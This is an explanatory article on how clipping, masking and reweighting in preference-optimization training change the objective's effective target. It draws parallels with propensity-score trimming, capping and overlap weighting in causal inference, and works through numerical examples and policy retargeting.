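# How clipping, masking and reweighting change the target of preference optimization

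## What a preference objective averages over

Preference optimization is the stage of training in which a language model learns from comparisons between responses. An annotator reads a prompt and two responses and marks the better one, and training then makes responses like it more probable. Developers rarely weight comparisons equally. They clip ratios that grow too large, mask tokens, skip prompts, filter out doubtful pairs and reweight losses, mostly to keep training stable or the data clean. Any of these can also change what the training objective averages over, and therefore which model scores best on it. Statisticians who estimate the effects of medical treatments met the same problem earlier and have more exact terms for it.

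### A treatment study and its target population

Suppose researchers use hospital records to study chemotherapy for breast cancer. Doctors chose who received the drug, so treated and untreated patients differ, most obviously in the stage of their disease. The researchers must first choose an estimand, the quantity they want to learn, regardless of how they will estimate it. *Choosing the Causal Estimand for Propensity Score Analysis of Observational Studies* (Greifer and Stuart, 2021) describes an estimand as the causal effect with reference to a specific target population. "The effect of chemotherapy on survival" is not yet an estimand because it doesn't specify a population. The average effect over all patients in the records is an estimand, and so is the average effect over those who received the drug. These averages can differ when the drug helps some patients more than others.

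The propensity score, e(x), is the probability that a patient with characteristics x receives the treatment. Suppose the records hold 100 patients at each of stages I, II and III, and doctors gave chemotherapy to 20 patients at stage II and 80 at stage III. The scores for those two stages are 0.2 and 0.8. Within these two stages, most treated patients are at stage III and most untreated patients are at stage II, so a plain comparison of the two groups would largely compare the stages. Inverse probability weighting corrects this by weighting each patient by one divided by the probability of the treatment that patient got. A treated stage II patient counts five times and an untreated one 1.25 times. After weighting, the treated and untreated groups each contain the equivalent of 100 patients at stage II and 100 at stage III. *Overlap, matching, or entropy weights* (Matsouaka, Liu and Zhou,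 2022) calls this weighted sample a pseudo-population. The method assumes that the records include every characteristic that influences both treatment and survival.

No stage I patient received the drug, so the propensity score there is zero and the inverse weight, one divided by the score, is undefined. *Asymptotic causal inference with observational studies trimmed by the estimated propensity scores* (2017) uses this example, in which clinicians redefine the study population as stages II to IV and thereby change the estimand. Stage I violates overlap, also called positivity, the condition that every kind of patient has a real chance of each treatment. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A tutorial for propensity score weighting methods*, distinguish structural failures like this one from random failures, in which a finite sample happens to include too few patients from some group. A larger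 sample can fix a random failure but not the structural failure at stage I.

Suppose chemotherapy lowers survival by 1 percentage point at stage I and raises it by 4 points at stage II and 12 at stage III. The average effect is 5 points over all three stages and 8 points over stages II and III. An analyst who drops stage I will find 8, no matter how many records the hospital supplies.

Li, Morgan and Zaslavsky (2016), in *Balancing Covariates via Propensity Score Weighting*, put all such choices into one formula. Let f(x) be the distribution of patients' characteristics and τ(x) the effect among patients with characteristics x. For any non-negative function h(x), the estimand is

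τ_h = ∫ τ(x) h(x) f(x) dx / ∫ h(x) f(x) dx.

The choice of h determines which population the average covers. Setting h = 1 gives the average over everyone, and h = e(x) gives the average over the treated. Setting h to 0 at stage I and 1 elsewhere gives the average over the population as the clinicians redefined it.

### From comparisons to a policy

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the usual pipeline of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A developer takes a model already fine-tuned on good demonstrations, samples a pair of responses (y, y′) to each prompt x, and asks annotators which they prefer. The Bradley–Terry model turns these choices into scores. It assumes that each response has a reward r(x, y) and that

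P(y beats y′ | x) = σ( r(x, y) − r(x, y′) ),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function. Equal rewards mean an even chance, and a gap of 1 means about 73%. A separate network, the reward model, learns r by minimising the average of −log σ( r(winner) − r(loser) ) over the comparisons.

The model under training is a policy, π(y | x), a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. Training then looks for the policy that maximises

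E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref ).

Here π_ref is the reference policy, normally the model at the start of this stage. The KL divergence measures how far the new policy has moved from π_ref, and β sets how strongly the objective penalizes that movement. In the closed-form solution, π(y | x) is proportional to π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ). If the reference policy gives a response zero probability, the solution therefore does too, whatever the response's reward, which is another case of a failure of overlap.

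Many early RLHF efforts used proximal policy optimization (PPO) to maximise the objective. PPO takes several gradient steps on one batch of responses, so the policy being trained drifts from the one that produced them. It corrects for this drift with the importance ratio, which is a token's probability under the policy being trained divided by its probability under the policy that produced it. Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that PPO clips this ratio to a band around 1, so a token whose ratio falls outside the band can stop contributing to the update.

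*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which omits the value network that PPO trains to predict rewards. GRPO samples a group of responses to the same prompt and scores each by its reward minus the group's average, usually divided by the group's standard deviation.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs neither a reward model nor reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues solve the closed form for the reward, which gives β log( π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x) ) plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. Bradley–Terry uses only differences in reward, so the extra term cancels. With y_w for the winner and y_l for the loser, the loss on one comparison is

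ℓ = −log σ( β log( π(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_w | x) ) − β log( π(y_l | x)/π_ref(y_l | x) ) ).

The annotator need not be a person. According to Lambert, in *Lecture 6*, most modern DPO uses preferences that a strong model labelled.

### The weighted form of the objective

The DPO loss is an average over a dataset, and the dataset has more structure than the usual notation shows. Each record holds a prompt x, a pair (y, y′), an annotator u, and a label o for the response that won. Write q for the distribution of records. It splits into the steps by which the data arise:

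q(x, y, y′, u, o) = q(x) · q(y, y′ | x) · q(u | x, y, y′) · q(o | x, y, y′, u).

Training minimises L(θ) = E_q[ ℓ(θ; x, y, y′, o) ], where θ are the policy's parameters. The annotator u does not appear in the loss, but still affects the result because annotators choose differently.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, interpret the same data causally. The prompt and the pair are the treatment, the label is the outcome, and the probability of showing a given prompt and pair is the propensity. Their medical example shows why q(u | x, y, y′) needs its own term. Experts ask about niche topics and also tend to like detailed answers full of jargon. If users write their own prompts, the comparisons on those topics come disproportionately from experts, whose tastes differ from other users'. Overlap is also far harder to achieve than with hospital treatments,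 because the treatments here are texts. A dataset contains a tiny share of the possible texts, often with at most one user's judgement on each, so a reward model has to generalise to the rest from features that texts share.

Now multiply each loss by a non-negative weight w(x, y, y′, u, o), and let C = E_q[ w ] be the average weight, positive and finite. Then

A preference objective averages a loss ℓ over preference pairs drawn from a distribution q. If each pair's loss is multiplied by a nonnegative weight w, the objective becomes E_q[ w ℓ ] = Σ q w ℓ = C · Σ (q w / C) ℓ = C · E_q_w[ ℓ ], where C = Σ q w > 0 and q_w = q w / C. The weighted objective therefore equals C times the average of the original loss over pairs drawn from q_w instead of q.

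The function q_w is non-negative and sums to one, so it is a probability distribution, and C does not depend on θ. The same policy therefore minimises both the weighted loss on the original data and the unweighted loss on data from q_w. A weight of zero removes a record from the population, and a weight of two has the same effect as adding a second copy. The weight w has the same role as h in the treatment study.

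The effective target is the model that minimises the weighted loss, or maximises the objective if it is a reward. Changing the weights can move this target far enough to reverse which response gets the higher reward. Suppose that on one pair 60% of annotators prefer y and 40% prefer y′. A flexible enough model minimises the loss by matching these shares, so it gives y the higher reward. Doubling the minority's weight lowers the share for y to 0.6/(0.6 + 0.8), or 43%, so the model gives y′ the higher reward.

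Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, use the identity deliberately. They start from a self-selected pool of annotators and weight each one by the probability of being selected for a panel that matches the demographics of U.S. adults. The weighted objective amounts to drawing an annotator with probability proportional to the weight, then drawing one of that annotator's comparisons at random. They also prove that it equals, on average over the possible panels, the objective from drawing one panel and discarding everyone else. Random masking and fixed weights can therefore share a target. The equality holds only on average, however, and the experiment used a single panel of 145 people. On criteria written by a representative U.S. panel, the single-panel model beat the weighted model, and both beat the model trained on the unweighted pool.

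The identity requires weights that do not change with θ. An importance ratio depends on the policy being trained, so q_w changes at every step, and there may be no fixed distribution whose unweighted average loss the training minimises. Some multipliers in a gradient are also not weights in this sense. For example, the DPO gradient contains a factor that is larger for pairs the policy ranks wrongly, but this factor comes from differentiating the logistic loss, and the objective still counts every record once.

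Weights can also keep the target fixed when the samples come from a different distribution. The importance-sampling identity, E_p[ f ] = E_q[ f · p/q ], recovers an average over p from samples of q, and inverse probability weights do the same for the chemotherapy patients. In both settings, capping or dropping the weights shifts the average away from the chosen population.

### A biased estimate or a new target

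An analyst who reports 8 points after dropping stage I has either overestimated the effect on all patients by 3 or correctly estimated the effect at stages II and III. Barnard, Huling and Wolfson (2024), in *A Unified Framework for Causal Estimand Selection*, write the total error as a sum:

E( estimate ) − τ = ( E( estimate ) − τ_h ) + ( τ_h − τ ).

The first bracket is statistical bias, the difference between the estimator's expected value and the quantity its weights define. The second is estimand mismatch, the difference between that quantity and the one the researcher wanted. In the chemotherapy example, the statistical bias is zero and the mismatch is 3 points. Unlimited data can remove small-sample bias but not the mismatch.

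Both descriptions have defenders. Ma, Sant'Anna and colleagues (2026), in *Doubly Robust Estimators with Weak Overlap*, keep the original estimand. They write that trimming extreme observations "introduces bias for the original estimand" and that choosing another parameter redefines the causal question. Crump, Hotz and colleagues (2006), in *Moving the Goalposts*, openly change the estimand to the average effect in the subsample where the data allow the most precise estimate.

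Overlap weights, h = e(x)(1 − e(x)), have been interpreted in both ways. They favour patients who could have received either treatment. According to Li and colleagues, Crump and colleagues saw the resulting population only as a way to cope with a difficult inference about the population they cared about. Li and colleagues consider it clinically interesting in itself because it consists of the people who currently receive either treatment in substantial proportions. Barnard and colleagues are less sure of the clinical interpretation, because where doctors do not assign treatment equitably across demographic groups, a propensity score near one half does not necessarily mean that the right treatment for a patient is unclear.

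The formula is consistent with both readings because it fixes only τ_h. The mismatch also depends on τ, which does not appear in the weighted average and comes from what the researcher set out to learn. Likewise, in preference training the weighted loss determines the effective target, but whether that target is right depends on a stated aim (whose preferences, on which prompts). Sana and colleagues aim to represent U.S. adults, so for them the weights correct a biased pool. The same weights would introduce bias for a developer who wanted to serve the people in the pool. Even for U.S. adults, the correction is partial, since the quotas match seven attributes one at a time and the panel includes annotators from several locales.

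Some techniques are introduced without such an aim. Lambert justifies PPO's clipping on grounds of stability, as a way to prevent destructively large updates, and doesn't specify a population. Either description could then apply until the developer says what the objective was meant to average over.

### Where a weight can act

A weight can act on prompts, on responses or their tokens, on annotators, or on labels.

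Weighting that depends only on the prompt does not change how responses to the same prompt compare. If the policy class is well-specified, meaning it contains a policy that chooses the best response to every prompt, that policy stays optimal under any positive weights because there is no trade-off between prompts. Giving a prompt zero weight, however, removes all evidence about it from the objective. If the model is too limited to get every prompt right, training will favour the heavily weighted ones.

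*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) models each response pair as two independent draws from a sampling distribution and studies how that distribution, the preferences and the reference policy jointly determine what the model learns. If Bradley–Terry holds exactly, one set of rewards fits every pair, so with unlimited data, reweighting the pairs doesn't change the learned rewards as long as the remaining pairs still connect all the responses. If Bradley–Terry fails, the choice of pairs can change which response gets the highest reward. For example, suppose annotators prefer a to b, b to c, and c to a, each by 60 to 40. With equal weights, all three responses receive the same reward. Masking the comparison of c with a gives a the highest reward, while masking the comparison of a with b instead gives b the highest reward.

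PPO and GRPO usually compute their objectives token by token, so a weight can also remove one token and keep the tokens around it. The objective then averages over token positions within a response as well as over records.

Where annotators disagree, weighting them differently changes each response's share of the votes. A weight that depends only on the prompt and the pair leaves the shares unchanged, because it multiplies the votes on both sides equally. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) uses this distinction to separate what reweighting can and cannot achieve. If each of N people must count 1/N on every query, the model has only one permitted average to match on each query. If the weights can depend on the annotator and vary by query, a range of averages is permitted. Equal weighting is also a voting rule. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar cite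 a result that averaging over unobserved differences between annotators amounts to the Borda count, which ranks a response by the chance that a random annotator prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative.

Weighting labels selects on the outcome, and can shift the shares even though the same people judged the same pairs. Mild forms of this selection are easy to overlook. For example, Sana and colleagues build comparisons from numerical scores and drop ties. A higher threshold would discard near-ties too.

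### What "clipping" can mean

The word "clipping" refers to several different operations, and related terms are also used inconsistently. Matsouaka and colleagues use "trimming" for dropping participants and "truncation" for capping their weights. The same distinction applies in training, where masking is the equivalent of trimming. Li and colleagues, however, call a population "truncated" when they have dropped people from it entirely.

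PPO clips the importance ratio inside a minimum, so a token beyond the limit either loses its gradient or keeps it in full, depending on the direction of the change. When the ratio serves only as a fixed multiplier, a token whose ratio is capped stays in the average with a limited weight. Sana and colleagues mention clipping annotators' weights to control variance, which limits each annotator's influence. PPO implementations often clip the value network too, limiting how far its predictions can move from their earlier values, but this affects the policy's objective only indirectly. Gradient clipping shrinks a whole update when it exceeds a set size and leaves the relative weights of the records within that batch unchanged.

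## Trimming and capping propensity weights in treatment studies

In the chemotherapy example, doctors never gave the drug to stage I patients. More often, every kind of patient sometimes gets the treatment, but some kinds get it very rarely. Inverse probability weighting still works in principle, since every propensity score lies strictly between 0 and 1, but the estimate depends on a handful of people with very large weights. Analysts respond by dropping people with extreme scores (trimming), limiting their weights (capping), or choosing weights that never become extreme. Trimming changes the population over which the effect is averaged. Capping can make the treated and untreated groups represent different populations, in which case the difference between them is no longer the average effect for any single population.

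Three groups are enough to show this.

| Group | Share of population | Propensity score | Effect of treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0.5 | 2 |
| B | 30% | 0.2 | 4 |
| C | 20% | 0.02 | 10 |

The average effect over everyone is 0.5 × 2 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.2 × 10 = 4.2. Nearly half of that comes from group C, whose members almost never receive the treatment.

### Why extreme scores make estimates unstable

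In a study of 1,000 people, group C has 200 members, and about four of them are treated. Each treated member counts 50 times (1/0.02), so together they stand in for all 200. If one of them does 10 points better than expected by chance, the estimate rises by 0.5. The same difference for a treated person in group A, who counts twice, raises it by 0.02. In about 2% of such studies, nobody in group C receives the treatment, so the data contain no information about its effect there. Propensity scores near 1 cause the same problem in the untreated arm, because untreated people are rare and their weights, 1/(1 − e), are large.

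Crump and colleagues give a formula for this noise. Suppose outcomes have the same variance σ² in every group and in both arms. For a large sample of N people, the variance of the estimated average effect over those people is

(σ²/N) · E[ 1/( e(x)(1 − e(x)) ) ].

The quantity inside the expectation is 4 for group A, 6.25 for group B and 51 for group C. Its population average is 14.1, and group C accounts for 72% of that average despite being a fifth of the population.

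Real data can be worse. Li and colleagues compared medical spending between White and Asian respondents to a U.S. survey, using the weights to make the two samples alike in health and background. Propensity here means the chance that someone with given characteristics is White. The comparison is descriptive because nobody assigns race. One Asian woman with a body mass index of 55.4 had a propensity close to 1, so her inverse weight was 32% of the total for all 1,522 Asian respondents. Weighting left the two groups less alike than they were without it.

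### Trimming to an interval

Trimming keeps only people whose propensity score e(x) lies between a cut-off α and 1 − α, inclusive. In the formula for the weighted average effect τ_h, h(x) is 1 for the people kept and 0 for everyone else. Treated people get the weight h/e and untreated people get h/(1 − e), so both arms represent the same population. With α = 0.1, group C drops out and the estimate becomes (0.5 × 2 + 0.3 × 4)/0.8 = 2.75.

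Discarding data can make an estimate more precise because the discarded people may add more noise than information. Crump and colleagues work out where the balance lies. It pays to keep a group as long as its value of 1/(e(1 − e)) is at most twice the average among the people kept. If even the most extreme group passes that test, nobody should go. Otherwise the best cut-off solves

1/( α(1 − α) ) = 2 · E[ 1/( e(x)(1 − e(x)) ) | α ≤ e(x) ≤ 1 − α ].

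In the three-group example, the average over groups A and B is 4.84, so the limit is 9.69. Groups A and B are below the limit, and group C, at 51, is above it. Solving for α gives about 0.117, which is close to the 0.1 in the rule of thumb that made the method popular. Crump, Hotz and colleagues (2009), in *Dealing with limited overlap in estimation of average treatment effects*, recommend dropping everyone with an estimated score outside the range 0.1 to 0.9, which approximates the best cut-off for a wide range of score distributions. The calculation doesn't use outcomes, only scores, so an analyst can't use it to pick the sample that gives the result they want.

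The rule can remove most of the people in a study. In a well-known dataset on labour market programmes, where participants and comparison workers had very different earnings histories, the optimal cut-off in Crump and colleagues' earlier version drops 2,363 of 2,675 people. They calculate that this cuts the variance by a factor of 160,000. A reduction that large mainly indicates that the data could never have supported an estimate of the average effect for everyone.

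Results can also depend on the cut-off. When Li and colleagues compared White with Hispanic respondents, inverse weighting gave a spending gap of $512. Discarding respondents with propensity scores outside 0.01 to 0.99 gave $446, outside 0.05 to 0.95 gave $1,247, and outside 0.1 to 0.9 gave $1,166. Some of this variation is probably noise, since the $512 estimate has a standard error of $359, but we can't tell from these figures alone how much is noise and how much comes from the change in population.

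Trimming sometimes barely changes the estimate. Li and colleagues also report results for right heart catheterisation, a procedure for measuring heart function in critically ill patients. Among patients who had the procedure, its estimated effect on 30-day survival was −5.81 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.67. Trimming to propensity scores between 0.1 and 0.9 left 4,728 of 5,735 patients and gave an estimate of −5.90, with a standard error of 1.43. This cut the standard error almost in half, but the untrimmed estimate is too noisy to establish that the dropped patients respond to the procedure as the others do.

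### Overlap weights

Overlap weights replace the sharp cut-off with a gradual one, h(x) = e(x)(1 − e(x)). A treated person gets weight 1 − e(x) and an untreated person gets e(x), so each person counts in proportion to their probability of being in the other group. No weight can exceed 1. In the spending comparison, the largest share of the total weight carried by any one Asian respondent fell from 32% to 0.08%.

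In the three-group example, h is 0.25 for group A, 0.16 for group B and 0.0196 for group C. Multiplying by the population shares gives 0.125, 0.048 and 0.0039, and the estimate is

(0.125 × 2 + 0.048 × 4 + 0.0039 × 10)/0.1769 ≈ 2.72.

*PSweight* (Zhou, Tong and colleagues, 2020), which describes a software package for these methods, calls overlap weighting a continuous version of trimming. The two results, 2.72 and 2.75, are close, which fits that description, though the two populations differ. Overlap weighting keeps group C at about 2% of the total and raises group A from half to 71%.

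Li and colleagues prove that when outcomes are equally variable everywhere, no choice of h gives a smaller large-sample variance than overlap weights. In the example, the factor multiplying σ²/N falls from 14.1 for the full average to 6.1 with trimming and 5.7 with overlap weights. This precision comes from averaging over a population that depends on the propensity scores. The overlap population resembles the people who were treated if treatment is rare for everybody, and the whole sample if every score is near one half. Two hospitals with the same patients but different prescribing habits would therefore estimate effects for different populations, even if both used overlap weights.

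### Why capping is different

Capping keeps everyone in the sample but limits their weights. With a maximum of M, the treated weight becomes min(1/e(x), M) and the untreated weight becomes min(1/(1 − e(x)), M). Analysts usually then normalise by dividing each arm's weighted total by the sum of its weights. Some papers call capping "trimming", including *Weight Trimming and Propensity Score Weighting* (Lee, Lessler and Stuart, 2011). Truncated importance ratios in model training are caps of the same kind.

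With a cap of M = 10, the treated weights in groups A and B stay at 2 and 5, while the weight in group C falls from 50 to 10. The weighted treated arm then contains groups A, B and C in the proportions 0.5, 0.3 and 0.04, which normalise to 59.5%, 35.7% and 4.8%. The untreated weights are all well below the cap, so the weighted untreated arm still has the original 50%, 30% and 20%.

Suppose untreated people in all three groups have an outcome of 0. Treated outcomes then equal the effects, and the estimate is (0.5 × 2 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.04 × 10)/0.84 ≈ 3.10. If untreated people in group C instead have an outcome of 5 and treated people 15, the effect there is still 10. But the treated average becomes (1 + 1.2 + 0.6)/0.84 ≈ 3.33 and the untreated average becomes 0.2 × 5 = 1. The estimate falls to about 2.33 because group C's outcome without treatment is higher, even though the effect in every group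 is the same.

Write p₁(x) and p₀(x) for the make-up of the two arms after weighting, and μ₀(x) for the average untreated outcome among people of kind x. The estimate converges to

Σ p₁(x) τ(x) + Σ ( p₁(x) − p₀(x) ) μ₀(x).

The first sum is an average treatment effect, 3.10 here. The second compares different people with each other and equals (0.048 − 0.2) × 5 ≈ −0.76. Inverse weights, trimming and overlap weights all make p₁ equal to p₀, so the second sum is zero. With capping, it remains no matter how large the study is. If the treatment had no effect on anyone, trimming and overlap weights would correctly give zero, but this capped estimate would still be about −0.76, so the treatment would look harmful.

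The trouble comes from altering one arm without the other, which a cap can avoid. *Causal inference in absence of positivity* (Matsouaka and Zhou, 2020) tabulates the function h and the estimand for many weighting schemes. For capping, the tabulated function depends on the treatment arm, and the estimand is left blank. The text also gives a version that uses the same function for both arms, with h(x) = e(x)/α when the score is below α. In the example, with α = 0.1, this version multiplies group C's weights by 0.2 in both arms and gives 3.10 whatever the untreated outcomes are. This is a true weighted average effect for a population in which group C counts one fifth as much as before.

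Trimming can go wrong in the same way if analysts apply it to one arm. To estimate the effect on people who received a treatment, they leave the treated unweighted and weight the untreated by e/(1 − e), which becomes very large for scores near 1. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Average treatment effect on the treated, under lack of positivity*, find no common practice for trimming these weights. Some researchers drop high-scoring people from both arms. Others, including Liu and colleagues, drop or cap only the untreated, and they acknowledge that this changes the target. Dropping only the untreated also leaves high-scoring treated people without counterparts, so differences in untreated outcomes can enter the estimate, as they do under capping.

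*A review and evaluation of doubly robust approaches* tested two levels of capping on propensity scores in simulations, and the results fit this account. Milder capping consistently helped when the model for the scores was correct. Stronger capping often helped too, particularly in small samples, but in some conditions it caused a bias that persisted in large samples even with a correct score model. The paper's explanation is that capped scores no longer adjust fully for differences between the arms. A cap that improves the estimate in a study of 500 people can therefore worsen it in a study of 5,000, because the larger study has less noise to remove but the same bias.

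### Cut-offs that depend on estimated scores

So far we have assumed that the scores are known. In practice researchers estimate them, typically with a logistic regression, so whether a person near the cut-off is trimmed can vary from sample to sample. Crump and colleagues avoid the issue by estimating the effect for the people their sample retains, arguing that this group is known and the ideal one is not. Yang and Ding, in *Asymptotic causal inference with observational studies trimmed by the estimated propensity scores*, want to draw conclusions about the population whose true scores fall inside the interval, so they also have to account for uncertainty about who belongs to it.

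The difficulty is mathematical. A sharp cut-off jumps from 0 to 1, and the usual approximations for standard errors require smooth functions. Yang and Ding replace the jump with a steep slope,

h_ε(x) = Φ_ε( e(x) − α₁ ) · Φ_ε( α₂ − e(x) ),

where α₁ and α₂ are the lower and upper cut-offs and Φ_ε is the cumulative normal distribution with standard deviation ε. A small ε makes the curve almost identical to the sharp rule. Researchers can then use the bootstrap, which repeats the whole analysis on resampled data, to get standard errors that cover both steps. For the ordinary average effect, the extra uncertainty from estimating the boundary vanishes as ε shrinks. For the effect on the treated it does not, and ignoring it can make confidence intervals too wide or too narrow.

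They use the method to estimate the effect of smoking on lead in the blood, with data from a U.S. health survey on 679 smokers and 2,661 non-smokers. Smokers and non-smokers overlapped little at propensity scores below 0.05 or above 0.6, so they kept only people with scores in between. The sharp rule gave an increase of 0.646 micrograms per decilitre and two smooth versions gave 0.661 and 0.632, with standard errors of about 0.13, so the sharp cutoff made little difference in this study.

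Using the wrong model for the propensity scores matters more. In one of Yang and Ding's simulations, treatment depended on squared terms that the fitted model left out. The average effect in the intended population was 5.96, but the estimates centred on roughly 9. Misestimated scores lead to both wrong weights and the wrong people being kept in the sample, and smoothing the cut-off corrected neither error.

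### Who remains in the study

"Patients with propensity scores between 0.1 and 0.9" is an exact definition, but a doctor couldn't apply it at a bedside. A logistic model computes the score from a weighted sum of characteristics such as age, income and education, so the cut-offs keep everyone whose sum falls between two values. An older patient on a low income may be kept while a younger one on the same income is dropped, and the reverse may hold at another level of education. Matsouaka and Zhou describe the kept patients as enclosed between hyperplanes, and warn that this population may be impossible to explain succinctly to a layman. Other statisticians have used decision trees to approximate it with simple rules, but Matsouaka and Zhou say this isn't always feasible when there are many characteristics of different types.

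They consider the overlap population easier to describe, as the patients for whom clinicians are unsure which treatment is better, and compare it to the swing voters a political campaign tries to reach. Barnard and colleagues' doubt about interpreting scores near one half as uncertainty applies here too, because such scores could also come from two hospitals that are each certain but disagree.

Trimming large weights tends to exclude the people with the largest effects if weights and effects are positively correlated, as Huang, Soriano and Pimentel (2024) point out in *Design Sensitivity and Its Implications for Weighted Observational Studies*. In the three-group example, the group in which treatment is rarest has the largest effect, and trimming lowers the average from 4.2 to 2.75. If the effects were reversed, so that group A gained 10 and group C gained 2, the full average would be 6.6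 and trimming would raise it to 7.75. The direction of the change therefore depends on why treatment is rare. Trimming makes a drug look better if doctors withhold it where it does little good, but worse if patients who would gain a lot can't afford it.

Trimming removes the groups for which the data provide the least information about treatment effects, so analysts usually have to rely on medical knowledge or extrapolation to estimate how far the average effect has moved.

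### Correcting the bias or narrowing the question

Ma and Wang (2018), in *Robust Inference Using Inverse Probability Weighting*, keep the original average as their target and treat the change caused by trimming as a bias to correct. They show that ad hoc trimming invalidates the usual confidence intervals for that average, even in large samples. They estimate the bias, subtract it, and use resampling to build intervals that remain valid over a wide range of cut-offs. They choose the cut-off from the data by minimising an estimate of the mean squared error, which counts both bias and noise.

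The main correction methods in the review by Matsouaka and colleagues trim people whose weights have denominators near zero, then use the pattern among the other people to estimate what was lost. This works if outcomes change smoothly as the scores become extreme. The correction falls short in the three-group example, where they don't. The full average is 0.8 × 2.75 plus 0.2 times the effect in group C. A straight line through the effects in groups A and B predicts an effect of 5.2 in group C, which gives a corrected average of 3.24. This is closer than 2.75 to the true full average of 4.2, but still well below it, because the true effect in group C is far larger than 5.2. Actual methods are more careful than this, but they also depend on some continuity between the people they keep and the people they trim.

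*A Sensitivity Approach to Causal Inference Under Limited Overlap* (2025) also describes the bias from trimming as fundamental. Its simulations vary the share of the population that lacks overlap. An untrimmed estimator that combines weights with an outcome model has wide intervals that fluctuate around the true effect, while the trimmed estimator moves steadily away from the true effect as that share grows. Because the trimmed estimates are precise, a reader who saw only those results could easily assume they were accurate.

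One reason to narrow the question is that the original average may not be useful. Li and colleagues note that it measures the effect of switching an entire population from one treatment to the other, which hardly anyone would do with a drug known to harm certain patients. Many datasets also don't represent a natural population, so an average over everyone in them has no special importance. Matsouaka and Zhou give the example of a breastfeeding study that includes women who cannot breastfeed for medical reasons, where estimating an effect for their infants has no practical use. Crump and colleagues add that randomised trials routinely recruit unrepresentative patients to get a more reliable comparison, and that a precise answer for some group is enough when the question is whether a drug harms anybody.

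Besides improving precision, trimming can make a study more robust to unmeasured confounding. Huang and colleagues study how strong an unmeasured cause of both treatment and outcome could be before a large study would lose its ability to detect an effect. In their data on Colombian municipalities and the 2016 peace referendum, dropping scores above 0.9 for one of their hypotheses removes 3 of 1,123 observations and makes the study noticeably more robust by one such measure. This narrows the study population only slightly, unlike the trimming that drops 88% of the sample in the labour market data.

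Matsouaka and colleagues suggest choosing between the positions according to why overlap fails. Bias correction assumes that the failure is random and that an average effect for the whole population exists and can be estimated. If the failure is structural, as at stage I, it is more honest to narrow the population. Groups such as C fall in between, since treatment there is rare but possible. A health service deciding whether to extend the treatment to group C would be wrong to rely on 2.75, however precise that estimate is. A study may also aim to learn whom to treat rather than to estimate an average effect. In Kallus's retargeting method, which has this aim, changing the population can leave the best treatment rule unchanged.

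### Diagnostics and reporting

A common check on weights is the effective sample size, which Matsouaka and Zhou define for each arm as

(Σ w)² / Σ w².

It is the number of equally weighted people who would give about the same precision. The figures below are for the study of 1,000 people, 314 of whom were treated.

| Method | Treated arm: A / B / C | Untreated arm: A / B / C | Effective treated sample | Estimate |
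|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse weights | 50 / 30 / 20% | 50 / 30 / 20% | 80 | 4.2 |
| Trimming to 0.1–0.9 | 62.5 / 37.5 / 0% | 62.5 / 37.5 / 0% | 256 | 2.75 |
| Overlap weights | 70.7 / 27.1 / 2.2% | 70.7 / 27.1 / 2.2% | 299 | 2.72 |
| Treated weights capped at 10 | 59.5 / 35.7 / 4.8% | 50 / 30 / 20% | 243 | 3.10 or 2.33 |

Four people in group C reduce the effective sample size of the 314 treated people to 80. Each remedy at least triples the effective sample size but moves the estimate away from 4.2. Effective sample size can therefore be used to detect instability, but not to check whether the average still covers the right people.

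Balance checks detect a different problem, which is imbalance between the arms. The standardised difference is the gap between the arms' weighted averages of a characteristic, divided by a typical standard deviation. Zhou and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that it should stay below 0.1. For membership of group C, the capped weights give 0.46, well above that threshold. Trimming and overlap weights give exactly zero because the arms match, even though both methods change the population being studied. To detect that change, analysts have to compare each arm with the population they originally meant to study. *PSweight* can compare each arm with a target population, but it uses the target implied by the chosen h. With h set to 1, for the whole population, the trimmed arms in the example differ from the target by 0.61.

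The most direct remedy is a table showing which participants trimming kept and which it removed. Yang and Ding report these numbers by treatment arm for their smoking study.

| | Kept | Dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Smokers | 568 | 111 |
| Non-smokers | 1,978 | 683 |

The rule removed 16% of smokers and 26% of non-smokers. Adding average age, income and education to each column would let readers judge whether the result applies to them. Separating people dropped for low scores from those dropped for high scores would also help, as the two groups may have little in common. Overlap weights don't remove anyone completely, so the equivalent is a weighted version of the patient characteristics table that opens most clinical papers. Matsouaka and Zhou relay a recommendation to print it next to the ordinary table, and Zhou and colleagues' software produces the figures.

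Because the cut-off is partly arbitrary, estimates at several cut-offs are more informative than an estimate at one. *Two-stage matching-adjusted indirect comparison*, a paper on comparing treatments from separate trials, suggests capping weights progressively to find a suitable level, and cautions that lower caps add bias and shift the target population further. If the estimate stays about the same while its standard error shrinks, as in the catheterisation study, the choice of cut-off hardly matters. If the estimate doubles, as in the spending comparison, readers should see the results at every cut-off tried. Where the effect can be estimated precisely for a subgroup but not for the full population, Crump and colleagues propose publishing both estimates.

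## Reweighting people without changing the best policy

A health service deciding whom to treat needs to know whether treatment is better than no treatment for each kind of patient. It doesn't need an accurate average effect. In the three-group example, trimming and overlap weights lowered the average effect from 4.2 to about 2.7, but the effect is positive in all three groups, so the best rule is still to treat everyone. If treatment harmed group C, the best rule would be to treat only A and B, even if group C were given a smaller weight.

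Kallus (2019), in *More Efficient Policy Learning via Optimal Retargeting*, turns this observation into a method. The analyst first shifts the population towards people for whom the data are informative, a step Kallus calls retargeting, and then looks for the rule that works best in the new population. Under one condition, that rule is also best for the original population.

### Why the best policy stays the same

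A policy here is a treatment rule, with π(a | x) the probability of giving treatment a to a person with characteristics x. Let μ(a | x) be the average outcome of that treatment among such people, with higher values better. The weighted value of a policy is

V(π; w) = E[ w(x) Σ_a π(a | x) μ(a | x) ].

Setting w = 1 gives the ordinary value in the original population. By Kallus's Lemma 2.1, every strictly positive w gives the same set of best policies if the policy class is well-specified, meaning that at least one policy in it picks a best treatment for every kind of person.

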